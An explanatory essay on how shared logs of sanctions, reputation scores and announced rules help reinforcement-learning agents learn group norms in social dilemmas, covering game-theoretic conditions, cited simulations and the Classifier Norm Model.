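# Public sanction records and learning among reinforcement-learning agents

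## Social dilemmas, punishment and learning agents

A public sanction record is a shared log of who could have punished whom, in what circumstances, and whether they did. A sanction is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another and leaves it worse off, such as a driver's honk or a diner's one-star review. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which a software agent sanctions another by firing a beam that freezes it for a while. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) proposes a shared log for systems like self-driving cars from competing companies. These companies may not want to reveal what their agents are rewarded for, but they could let every car see which behaviour draws a honk. The proposal responds to the old problem that agents that each pursue their own reward often do badly as a group, and that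 punishment, the obvious remedy, creates further problems.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the total reward it can expect. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in situation s, and after each step it moves that estimate part of the way toward what it has just experienced:

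$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, α sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one in case it is better. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) identifies this as the difference from supervised learning, where the training data contain the correct answers. An agent that has never been punished, or seen another agent punished, therefore has no evidence that a rule of conduct exists.

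The simplest way to train many agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, the environment keeps changing, and an action that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now. Albrecht and colleagues warn that this can make agents cycle through behaviours, each adapting to what the rest have already stopped doing. Having many agents also makes it harder to work out whose action produced a given reward.

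### Why independent learners defect

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each has a reason not to. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two agents choose at the same time. Each cell of the table gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions that make such a table a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (2 against 1), being exploited (2 against 0), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2 against 1.5). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (defecting against a cooperator yields 3, and cooperating yields 2) or fear (defecting against a defector yields 1, and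 cooperating yields 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives.

Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 2p on average, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is 1 more whatever p is. A learner that compares its two actions will therefore find defection better at every stage of training, and so will its partner. Both drift to defection and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

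Repeating a game can in principle sustain cooperation. An agent that remembers the previous round can play tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move, and if the game goes on long enough, defecting against such an agent yields less than cooperating. Learning agents often fail to discover this strategy. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of agents that could see both players' last moves, in games with only a 5% chance of stopping after each round, and started them from mutual cooperation. Cooperation emerged robustly only in games that were no longer social dilemmas, because cooperating was already the better choice whatever the partner did.

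Still, learning does not always lead to defection. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents, each playing all the others and adjusting its strategy in small steps in whatever direction most improved its own payoff. When every agent learned at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. When speeds varied, it settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives some defections, and payoffs came close to the best possible. Cooperating pays only if the partner responds to it strongly enough, and the slow learners were still responding strongly when the fast learners might otherwise have led the population into defection. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that pairs of Q-learners also cooperate when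 they retain past experience and give heavy weight to the future, and that defection takes over when they discard experience or become short-sighted. Mutual defection should therefore be expected from simple learners in a plain dilemma, but there are enough exceptions that a simulation of punishment needs a comparison group without it.

### Free riding and getting started

With more than two agents, the standard model is the public goods game. Suppose five agents have one unit each and can put it into a common pool, which is tripled and divided equally among all five. Each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the other four gain 0.6 each. If all five contribute, each gains 2 units. If only four contribute, the fifth gains 2.4. Each agent therefore does better by leaving the others to contribute, which is known as the free-rider problem.

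The start-up problem, by contrast, arises when there are several ways to cooperate and no agreement on which to adopt. Vinitsky and colleagues, who take both terms from the sociologists Marwell and Oliver, built it into two simulated games. In the first, agents eat apples that grow faster as the mix of two kinds of pollution becomes more lopsided, so the group has to pick one kind to clean. If half the agents clean one kind and half the other, no apples grow despite their work. In the second, berries come in three colours, and each colour ripens faster the larger its share of the field. Everyone gains if the group plants a single colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green.

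Fear and greed tend to discourage work at different stages of training. Early on, few agents work steadily at anything, and an agent holds back for fear that its effort will be wasted. Later, when most agents are working, the motive to hold back is greed. Punishing idlers counters greed, but it does little to reduce fear unless the punishers also agree on what counts as the right kind of work. If half the group punishes agents for planting red and the other half punishes them for planting green, agents don't learn which colour to plant. Such agreement is a norm, a shared pattern of which behaviour is punished and which is not.

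### What punishment has to achieve

In the earlier table, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. If a defector is punished with probability 0.3 and loses 4 when punished, its expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, so the same learners that drifted to defection should drift towards cooperation. At a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is only 0.8, and defection remains the better choice.

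The accuracy of punishment matters as much as its severity. If cooperators are also hit, with probability 0.1, they lose 0.4 on average, and the gap that punishment opens between the two actions shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8, which is too small to deter defection. In general, the difference between the two probabilities of being hit, multiplied by the size of the penalty, must exceed the gain from defecting. Punishment could be misdirected in the simulations because the beam has other uses. In the apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, two hits removed a rival for a time. Hits earned no reward, but where apples were scarce, agents learned to fire often to have the apples to themselves. An observer who sees only that a beam hit an agent can't tell whether the hit was meant to punish that agent or to keep it away from the apples.

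Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, derived the condition under which contributing gives an agent a higher payoff in the five-agent public goods game above. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor by δ, the total fine of 4δ must exceed the 0.4 that a contributor loses, so δ must be above 0.1. The cost of imposing fines doesn't affect this condition, because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. In their simulations, agents followed a built-in procedure for deciding when to fine. Fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tried, up to 1.4, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. Learning therefore favours contributing when the condition is met, but not always strongly enough to produce full cooperation.

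### Who pays for it

The built-in procedure hides the fact that agents need a reason to punish when punishing is optional and costly. Suppose one of the five agents is free riding, and fining it costs the punisher 0.7. If the fine makes the offender contribute in the next round, every member of the group receives 0.6 from that contribution. The punisher has then lost 0.1 overall, while each of the three bystanders has gained 0.6. If the offender contributes for two rounds, the punisher gains 0.5 and each bystander gains 1.2. However long the effect lasts, a bystander does better than the punisher because it receives the same benefit without paying for the fine.

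Punishment is thus also a public good, and agents that contribute but leave the punishing to others are second-order free riders. They can undo cooperation that depends on punishment. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do, and over time displace them. Once punishers are few, ordinary free riding becomes advantageous again. Punishing can put an agent at a disadvantage even without a fee set by the rules of a game; *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* mentions retaliation and spent energy.

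Learning agents have the same problem. Tang and colleagues gave several standard learners the ability to punish and placed them in a foraging game where some agents could harvest forbidden berries, which did lasting harm to everyone else's crop. The independent learners never learned to stop them. Simulations differ a good deal on what might make an agent punish others when doing so lowers its own reward.

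Even when its members do punish, a group does not necessarily benefit. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games with 7,100 people under 360 sets of rules. Allowing punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss. The best predictor of this effect was whether players could communicate; whether they could see one another's earnings also helped. These results come from humans and may not carry over to software agents, but they are a good reason to distrust any study that counts contributions and leaves out the cost of the fines.

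### Who punishes, and what they must know

In direct punishment, the injured party punishes the offender. The victim was there, so no one else has to report the offence. In third-party punishment, a bystander who lost nothing from the offence gives up something to punish the offender. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, found in laboratory games that up to roughly 60% of such bystanders punished a breach of cooperation at their own expense, though victims punished much more strongly. A bystander has to witness the offence or hear about it, and has to regard it as an offence.

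Indirect reciprocity works without fines. An agent that helps another earns a good name, which leads others to help it later, while agents with a bad name are refused help. Refusing help is often safer than confrontation. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that people who respond to an offence with gossip or exclusion run less risk of retaliation than those who confront the offender. But indirect reciprocity depends heavily on information. Somebody must pass on what the agent did, and listeners must judge it by some standard, which they may not share. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, describes a model in which the population divides into "gossip groups", each with its own norm for judging the same conduct.

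Word of mouth among people also has a narrow reach. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* found that 74% of the gossip participants reported sending or receiving over ten days passed between just two people. News of sanctions among software agents can spread even less. Each sanction involves a punisher and a target, so if no one else sees it or hears of it, an agent in a group of ten learns on average from a fifth of the group's sanctions. A log open to everyone would supply all of them, along with the times an agent could have punished but chose not to. It would also spread the mistakes and the robberies. News of a sanction can be about a rule (this act draws punishment) or a reputation (this agent did it), and a learner can use one without the other. Does what agents learn to do, and whom they punish, depend on whether this news stays with the two agents involved, spreads by gossip,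 or goes into a record that all of them can read?

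## What can be shared: a log of sanctions, a reputation score or a ruling

Members of a group can share what they know about sanctions in several ways. They can publish every case and leave each agent to infer the rule, or they can reduce the cases to a reputation score for each agent. They can also let a recognised body announce what is punishable or settle disputes about who did what. These methods differ considerably in how much information they require and in what an agent can learn from them.

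### The public sanction record

Vinitsky and colleagues start from a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting in a shared world. Each agent observes only part of the world's state s, and the next state depends, partly by chance, on the current one and on everyone's actions. To describe sanctions, they add the following:

- J(s) is the set of sanctioning opportunities, the ordered pairs (i, j) in which agent i is able to sanction agent j. In their simulations, a pair belongs to the set when i's beam is ready to fire and j is within range.
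- c = C(s, i, j) is the context, meaning what i had observed and done up to the moment of its decision.
- z = Z(s, a, i, j) is the verdict, where a stands for all the agents' actions. It is 1 if i zaps j and 0 if i does not.

At time t every agent receives, on top of its own observation, the set of all such cases from the step before:

$$\mathcal{B}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\{(i,j,c,z)\;:\;(i,j)\in J(s_{t-1}),\; c=C(s_{t-1},i,j),\; z=Z(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},i,j)\}$$

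In a log of sanctions, the entry (3, 7, c, 1) means that agent 3 had the opportunity to sanction agent 7 in circumstances c and did so. Sixteen agents can produce up to 1,600 entries in 100 steps.

The context is the largest part. In principle it is the punisher's whole history, but in these simulations the punisher's current view is enough because conduct leaves visible traces. An agent that has just planted a red berry turns red, and one that eats may turn grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to catching a child with chocolate on its face, even though nobody saw it take the cookie. Rules about conduct that leaves no trace would need longer contexts. For cars, they imagine dash-cams and microphones streaming every case to a database, which would mean companies sharing a great deal of video.

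An entry with z = 0 counts as approval, because the agent had the chance to punish and didn't. These entries let a reader compute rates. If agents zapped red planters five times in 500 opportunities and green planters five times in 10, the counts are equal but the rates are 1% and 50%. Approval in this sense also covers an agent that was busy eating, was afraid of retaliation or didn't notice anything. A behaviour that everyone dislikes might therefore go unpunished nine times out of ten, so a reader needs to compare its punishment rate with those of other behaviours. The definition could instead treat a reward as approval and a withheld reward as disapproval, but Vinitsky and colleagues chose punishment because most research on norms is about punishment.

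The definition also assumes that everyone knows which acts are sanctions. A honk can be a rebuke or a warning, and drivers can usually tell which it is from the circumstances. In the simulated record, however, every zap gets a 1, whatever its purpose.

Vinitsky and colleagues say that a social scientist can treat this shared signal as gossip that spreads so fast that everyone hears of every case, while an engineer can treat it as a database that all cars read from and write to. The mathematics is the same because every agent ends up with the same entries either way. The model fits a database better, because real gossip takes time, gets distorted and probably seldom includes cases in which nobody was punished. The definition also allows a local version, in which an agent learns only of cases it took part in or saw.

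A sanction affects more agents than its target. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as information from other agents that, when added to an agent's context, reverses which of two actions the agent is more likely to take. That agent may only have watched the sanction or heard about it through gossip. This definition is broader than that of Vinitsky and colleagues, where a sanction must hurt its target, and it is closer to the purpose of a public record.

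### A log of eight entries

Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, are playing a game in which they plant and eat berries. An agent is red if it last planted red berries, green if it last planted green berries, and grey if it has been eating without planting.

| Entry | Could punish (i) | Target (j) | Context (c) | Punished? (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | Q is grey | 1 |
| 2 | P | R | R is red | 0 |
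| 3 | Q | R | R is red, with a ripe berry between them | 1 |
| 4 | R | Q | Q is green | 1 |
| 5 | R | P | P is red | 0 |
| 6 | Q | P | P is grey | 1 |
| 7 | R | Q | Q is grey | 0 |
| 8 | P | Q | Q is red | 0 |

An agent can look for the rule by sorting the entries by colour and ignoring the names. Red agents were punished at one of four opportunities, grey agents at two of three, and the green agent at the only one. This thin evidence suggests that the group wants red berries and dislikes idlers. P could not have worked this out alone. In the five entries that involve P, red agents were never punished and grey agents always were, but no green agent appears, so P would have to plant green to find out what happens.

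Each agent's score is the share of opportunities at which it was punished, whatever its colour at the time. P was punished at one of two opportunities, Q at two of four, and R at one of two, so all three score one half. But R was red both times, while Q was grey twice, green once and red once. Anyone choosing a partner by these scores would treat the most and least obedient agents alike.

One problem is that the score omits who did the judging. Only Q punished red agents, so a reader of the log who distrusts Q can remove entries 3 and 6. In the remaining entries, red agents were never punished in three opportunities, and R's record is clean. A reader who has only the scores can't remove Q's judgments. The score also omits the ripe berry in entry 3, which suggests that Q was stealing. Even the full log doesn't settle that, because z records what Q did, not whether Q was right. A rule against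 standing near someone else's berry would explain this single case just as well. More log entries would help decide between the two explanations, but more scores of the same kind would not.

Scores are still useful. When P meets R and must decide whether to help, P needs information about R, and one number takes much less data to send than eight entries with pictures. Groups can also form and spread scores in ways that avoid some of these losses, as the section on reputation describes.

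### What a reputation record must contain

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) works out how much a score can leave out and still support cooperation. In its model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs, play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma once, and move on. Each player sees only the other's record, which can contain errors.

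The simplest record depends only on an agent's own acts. Clark and colleagues call it first-order and give eBay as an example, since users there can't look up how a trader's past partners behaved. A second-order record also depends on what each partner did in the same encounter. Airbnb is closer to this, because a host can read what a guest wrote about earlier hosts. A still richer kind also depends on the partner's own record, so that defecting against a known cheat counts differently from defecting against an agent with a good reputation.

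In the prisoner's dilemma, the only way to punish a defector is to defect, so a record of only an agent's own acts gives the punisher the same black mark as the defector. Suppose a black mark reduces an agent's future payoffs by K. The agent will cooperate with a cooperator only if K is larger than g, the gain from defecting against one, and will punish a defector only if K is smaller than l, the loss from cooperating with one. Both conditions can hold only if g is less than l. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, g and l are both 1, so no value of K satisfies both. Clark and colleagues prove that whenever g is at least as large as l, universal defection is the only equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers what it is doing.

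Cooperation may still fail if l is larger than g. Suppose payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0. When agents live long and errors are rare, nearly everyone can cooperate if g is below 1 or l is above g + g². With g = 1.5, for example, l has to exceed 3.75. If neither condition holds, cooperation collapses completely, at least if we exclude equilibria in which a pair could agree on something better for both.

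Where g is 1 or more, cooperation also depends on some agents being "supercooperators", which cooperate with everybody, including defectors. They help to keep the number of defectors down. In the arrangement that Clark and colleagues construct, an agent collects black marks and becomes a permanent defector after a certain number of them. An agent one mark short of the limit cooperates with everyone to protect its record. Fewer agents then reach the limit, so the rest meet fewer defectors and collect fewer marks for punishing them.

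Recording what the partner did removes the difficulty. Defection then counts as an offence only if the partner cooperated. Agents start in good standing and cooperate with others in good standing. When either member of a pair is in bad standing, both defect, and an offender regains good standing after a set number of these mutual defections. This can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma without any further context in the record, again provided that agents live long and errors are rare.

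A record of each agent's own acts is also enough if agents can punish in a way they have no other reason to use. Clark and colleagues add an option to walk away, which leaves both agents with less than they would get from cooperating. Nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator, so walking away can be left out of the record. Zapping is also a separate act from free riding, but it works in the same way only where zapping a cooperative agent gains the punisher nothing. If the zap wins a ripe berry, a record that lists Q's two zaps without their contexts doesn't distinguish a rebuke (entry 6) from a probable theft (entry 3).

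These theorems show which behaviour can last once a population has adopted it. They don't establish whether trial-and-error learners would ever find it, and they take the records as given. Clark and colleagues suggest that agents reporting to a central database would have no reason to lie about a partner's acts, as long as the report doesn't affect their own record. If records take context into account, the report does affect the agent's own record, so an agent that has just defected gains by reporting that its partner defected too. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a group can obtain such information honestly.

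### A body that announces the rule

Publishing cases leaves every agent to generalise from them, and agents may generalise differently. A classification institution avoids this by announcing which acts are punishable, as a chief, a council of elders or a court might. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) treats punishing as a game in its own right. Each agent chooses how to classify acts as punishable or not, and these choices determine the penalties that agents impose on one another. It makes sense for an agent to punish whichever planters everyone else punishes, green or red, so many patterns are stable and the group has to settle on one.

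An announcement can settle it by creating what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. Each player follows a shared outside signal, and no player gains by ignoring it while the rest obey. A traffic light works like this, since a driver who sees green has good reason to go if the cross traffic is stopping at red. Write C* for the classification that the institution announces, C′ for any other that agent i might use instead, and v for i's payoff in the punishing game. The condition is that, on average over what the institution might announce,

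$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v_i(C_i^{*},C_{-i}^{*})\,] > \mathbb{E}\,[\,v_i(C_i',C_{-i}^{*})\,]$$

where the subscript −i refers to all the other agents. The condition takes for granted that the others follow the announcement. If nobody listens to a chief, an agent has no reason to listen either, so a newcomer has to find out which of the would-be authorities people actually obey.

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could do this. They placed it in a farming village with up to five crops, where "chieftains" announced at each step which fruit to harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong one. The researchers gave the agent a "normative module", which prompted it to predict whether the village would criticise each possible action and whether each chieftain would. The agent then gave more weight to the chieftains whose views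 matched the village's.

In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples and every villager ignored the call. The newcomer often picked apples anyway when it had only one villager to learn from, but almost entirely stopped when it had five, whereas an agent without the module kept picking them despite the criticism. In the second experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked the approved fruit at least 90% of the time in every version, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit. Each version ran only three times. More importantly, the villagers agreed from the start, and the benefit of harvesting a single crop existed only in the instructions. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can recognise authority, but they don't show an institution creating cooperation.

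*Altared Environments*, by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, comes closer to that, using sixteen reinforcement learners in a berry-planting game. An "altar" in the middle of the map displays the approved colour, red, and an agent that steps on it keeps the display in memory. An agent gains a net 10 points for zapping an agent of any other colour and loses 10 for zapping a red one. A comparison condition has the same rewards and penalties but no altar, so agents have to discover the rule from the points they gain or lose.

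More than 95% of the berries ended up a single colour in both conditions. With the altar, agents earned more from berries after penalties, and fewer idled or planted other colours. Their correct punishments kept increasing during training, while agents without the altar largely gave up punishing. When agents earned no points for punishing and there was no rule, they never settled on a colour. Only the altar differs between the first two conditions, so publishing the rule evidently helps. But agents in both conditions earned points for enforcing the rule, and announcing it without that reward might achieve much less.

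### A ruling on a disputed case

A ruling can also be about a single incident. Boyd and Mathew (2021) study pairs of agents that repeatedly choose whether to help each other, where helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Sometimes an agent means to help but fails without realising it. Its partner sees a defection and retaliates, and the first agent regards the retaliation as unprovoked. Under plain tit-for-tat, the reprisals can go on indefinitely.

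The proposed remedy is arbitration tit-for-tat. An agent cooperates if its partner is in good standing or if it is itself in bad standing, and otherwise defects. When it sees a defection that breaks these rules, it calls in an arbitrator, who judges correctly with probability a. If the arbitrator finds that the defection happened, the offender goes into bad standing. In the next round the offender cooperates while its partner defects, and both are then in good standing. If the arbitrator wrongly finds that no defection happened, the agent that complained goes into bad standing instead and has to cooperate while the other defects. Cooperation resumes after one round either way, because both agents act on the ruling even when one of them thinks it is wrong.

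The ruling still has to be right fairly often. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and mistakes are rare. An agent that doesn't complain after a defection can expect mutual cooperation in the next round, worth 3 − 1 = 2. If it complains, it gets 3 when the arbitrator is right and loses 1 when the arbitrator is wrong. If the arbitrator is right with probability a, this averages 3a − (1 − a) = 4a − 1. Complaining is better only if a is above 0.75, or b/(b + c) in general, which is the threshold that Boyd and Mathew give. A fee of 0.5 per complaint raises the threshold to 0.875, in line with their finding that accuracy must then be close to 90%.

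Public rulings decided by coin flip would not deter cheats. An agent that defects on purpose saves 1 immediately. In the next round it is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1, an average gain of 1, whereas honest cooperation would have brought 2. It therefore breaks even, or comes out slightly ahead if the relationship might end before that round. As mistakes become common, deterring cheats becomes the harder requirement to meet. Rulings then need an accuracy of about 0.8, or about 0.9 if half of all attempts to help go wrong.

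Arbitration can also work despite some favouritism. Boyd and Mathew let arbitrators excuse the mistakes of well-connected agents more readily than those of outsiders. The outsiders earned less, but under a wide range of conditions they still did better by cooperating with a well-connected partner than by avoiding it.

Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) tested arbitration with people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors. In *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common*, they report that players who used the arbitrator and also forgave earned the highest average payoffs. The model lacks this combination because its agents always retaliate after a ruling in their favour.

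### Working out the rule from behaviour

An agent might manage without logs, scores or rulings if it can see how others behave. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built learners that infer norms by watching other agents in a simulation without sanctions. Each learner has a list of 68 possible norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory or a duty to clean the river when it gets dirty. It assumes that the other agents know the norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own goals, so it treats behaviour that looks contrary to an agent's own interest as evidence for a norm.

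For each possible norm ν, the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

Suppose the learner starts out 5% confident that taking certain apples is banned. An agent passing such an apple would leave it 20% of the time without a ban and 95% of the time with one. Each time the learner sees an agent leave an apple, it therefore multiplies its odds of a ban by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Its confidence rises to 20% after one sighting, 54% after two, 85% after three and 96% after four.

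In the simulations, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that learning from sanctions by trial and error takes millions. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because their learner started with a list of possible norms that included the correct ones, a working model of its environment and a built-in disposition to obey any norms it found.

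By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For instance, it inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. No such ban existed, but the river never got that dirty because others kept cleaning it. The learner was also only 40% confident that farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner, which was a real norm, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones over several generations, bans survived well but the group lost its duties. Groups that started without norms converged on some, though many of these served no purpose.

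A record of sanctions could correct errors like these. It would show no one punished for moving beside a dirty river, but it might show a farmer punished for failing to pay. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions give agents both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it, and their experiments leave out both.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between learning a rule from public sanctions and being told it. A newcomer joins a scripted community with an arbitrary norm, such as queueing in an unusual way or letting only certain groups use a door. For 200 steps it sees everyone's actions, and a red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm. These sanctions are immediate and never mistaken, so the newcomer has something close to an ideal log. It then has to complete tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm, and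 it succeeds only if it finishes without a violation.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, succeeded 44.0% of the time when it had to infer the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% by inference. Two versions of a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values in Q-learning with a neural network, succeeded 8.0% and 12.7% of the time after a million steps of training on each norm. A learner with an accurate log can evidently do far worse than one given an accurate ruling.

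Much of the gap comes from how the language models used the evidence. Li and colleagues found that the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. People who did the same tasks mostly said that they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this imaginary rule 173 times without penalty (z = 0 in the notation of the public record), but dropped the idea only after one of its own moves drew a sanction.

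## Learning what the group punishes from a public log

The language models in *NormGym* learned mostly from their own violations and made little use of other agents' cases. Vinitsky and colleagues designed an agent, the Classifier Norm Model, that learns in the same way from every case in the log, whether or not it took part. It adds a norm classifier and a pseudoreward to an ordinary reinforcement learner. The classifier is a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The pseudoreward rewards the agent for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment and penalizes it for punishing when the classifier doesn't.

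The ordinary learner is A3C, a standard algorithm. Unlike Q-learning, which keeps a value for each action, A3C adjusts its policy directly. One part of its network picks actions and another estimates how much reward to expect, and actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. The agent sees an 88-by-88-pixel colour picture of its immediate surroundings and has a memory of earlier pictures. The classifier has no memory and works from a single picture.

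### From the log to a prediction

The algorithm cuts each episode of play into stretches of 100 steps and collects every sanctioning opportunity that arose in the whole group. For each opportunity it takes the picture that the potential punisher saw, together with the verdict. Most opportunities pass without a zap, so it draws a lopsided random sample of 32 punished cases and 1,024 unpunished ones. The classifier gives each case i a probability p_i that it ended in a zap. Training then changes the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from what happened:

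$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{32}\sum_{\text{zapped}}\log p_i+\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{\text{not zapped}}\log(1-p_i)\right)$$

The factor λ sets how fast the classifier learns compared with the rest of the agent. The classifier learns mostly from confident mistakes, because they add much more to its loss. A case that ended in a zap adds 0.01 if the classifier had given a zap a probability of 0.99, but 4.6 if it had given a probability of 0.01.

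Because the formula averages the two groups separately, the 32 zaps count for as much in total as the 1,024 cases without one. This changes what the classifier learns. Suppose the log contains 1,000 opportunities to zap grey idlers and 1,000 to zap red planters. The group took 40 of the first and 10 of the second, which are rates of 4% and 1%. A classifier trained on the raw log would learn these rates and would never predict a zap, since both are far below one half. With the balanced loss, the best possible output for a context c is

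$$p(c)=\frac{f_1(c)}{f_1(c)+f_0(c)}$$

where f₁ is the share of punished cases that have this context and f₀ is its share of unpunished cases. Grey agents make up 40 of the 50 punished cases (80%) and 960 of the 1,950 unpunished ones (49%), so their output is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.49) = 0.62. For red agents it is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.51) = 0.28. If the classifier predicts a zap whenever its output is above one half, it now predicts one for grey agents, although the group left them alone 96% of the time.

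The learning agent has learned which conduct the group punishes more often than usual. This is a sensible way to read the log, because an agent that did not punish counts as approving even if it was busy or looking elsewhere. It also means a slight tendency can turn into a clear rule, which matters once the rule affects behaviour.

### From the prediction to a punishment

Each agent trains its own classifier on the same log and does not share the result. When the agent can zap someone, its classifier uses the picture from just before to predict "zap" or "don't zap". The policy network combines this prediction with the features it has extracted from the current picture and chooses an action. If the agent zaps its target, the algorithm adds α to its reward when the prediction was "zap" and subtracts β when it was "don't zap". An agent that doesn't zap receives neither adjustment.

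Vinitsky and colleagues set β to twice α. Consider an agent that ignores its classifier and zaps at random, so that it goes against the group half the time. On average, each zap earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta=\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha-\alpha=-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$$

An agent whose zaps match its classifier's prediction with probability q earns (3q − 2)α per zap on average, so zapping raises its reward only if q is above two-thirds. Indiscriminate zapping does worse when the classifier seldom recommends punishment. For example, if the classifier predicts a zap at only one opportunity in five, an agent that zaps indiscriminately loses an average of 1.4α per zap. An agent that zaps only when its classifier recommends it earns α every time. An untrained agent that zaps indiscriminately therefore soon learns to stop.

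An agent earns the bonus when its own classifier labels its punishment correct. No other agent checks that label, so an agent with an inaccurate classifier earns the bonus for punishing the wrong conduct. The public log helps prevent this because all the classifiers learn from the same cases and should classify conduct similarly. The bonus also gives agents a reason to punish when doing so would otherwise be to their disadvantage.

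Classifier Norm agents receive no pseudoreward for obeying the norm, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners lose reward whenever they break a rule they believe in. A Classifier Norm agent uses its classifier to judge others, and learns that the same rule applies to itself only by getting zapped.

### A rule without names

The classifier trains on the context and verdict in each log entry, without the names of the two agents. It therefore learns which conduct draws punishment, but not which agents have behaved well or badly. It makes the same prediction for two agents of the same colour in the same position, whatever they did earlier.

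The classifier can rate an agent acceptable after it plants one right berry, even if it has planted the wrong one a hundred times, because its colour changes immediately. If one agent zaps everybody, its zaps count as much in the training sample as anyone else's, and the classifier cannot discount them. Using the log to track reputations would also require the agents' names.

The pictures still contain a little information about reputation, because a zapped agent carries a mark that others can see for up to 50 steps. A classifier could in principle learn whether the group tends to zap or spare marked agents, but the mark fades too soon to serve as a record of an agent's character.

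### Two games in which conduct is visible

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in the two games that the first section outlined. Köster, McKee and colleagues built the original version of the berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, for *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). It had 24 players and 685 plants in five colours. In that version, too, a player took on the colour of the berry it had last planted, so others could see what it had done. The later version has 16 players and three colours. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a public collection of games for testing groups of agents, the berries start unripe and evenly divided among the colours, and players can replant only unripe ones.

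Replanting earns no reward by itself. An agent that switches a patch from green to red loses time it could have spent eating, and all sixteen agents share the benefit of faster ripening.

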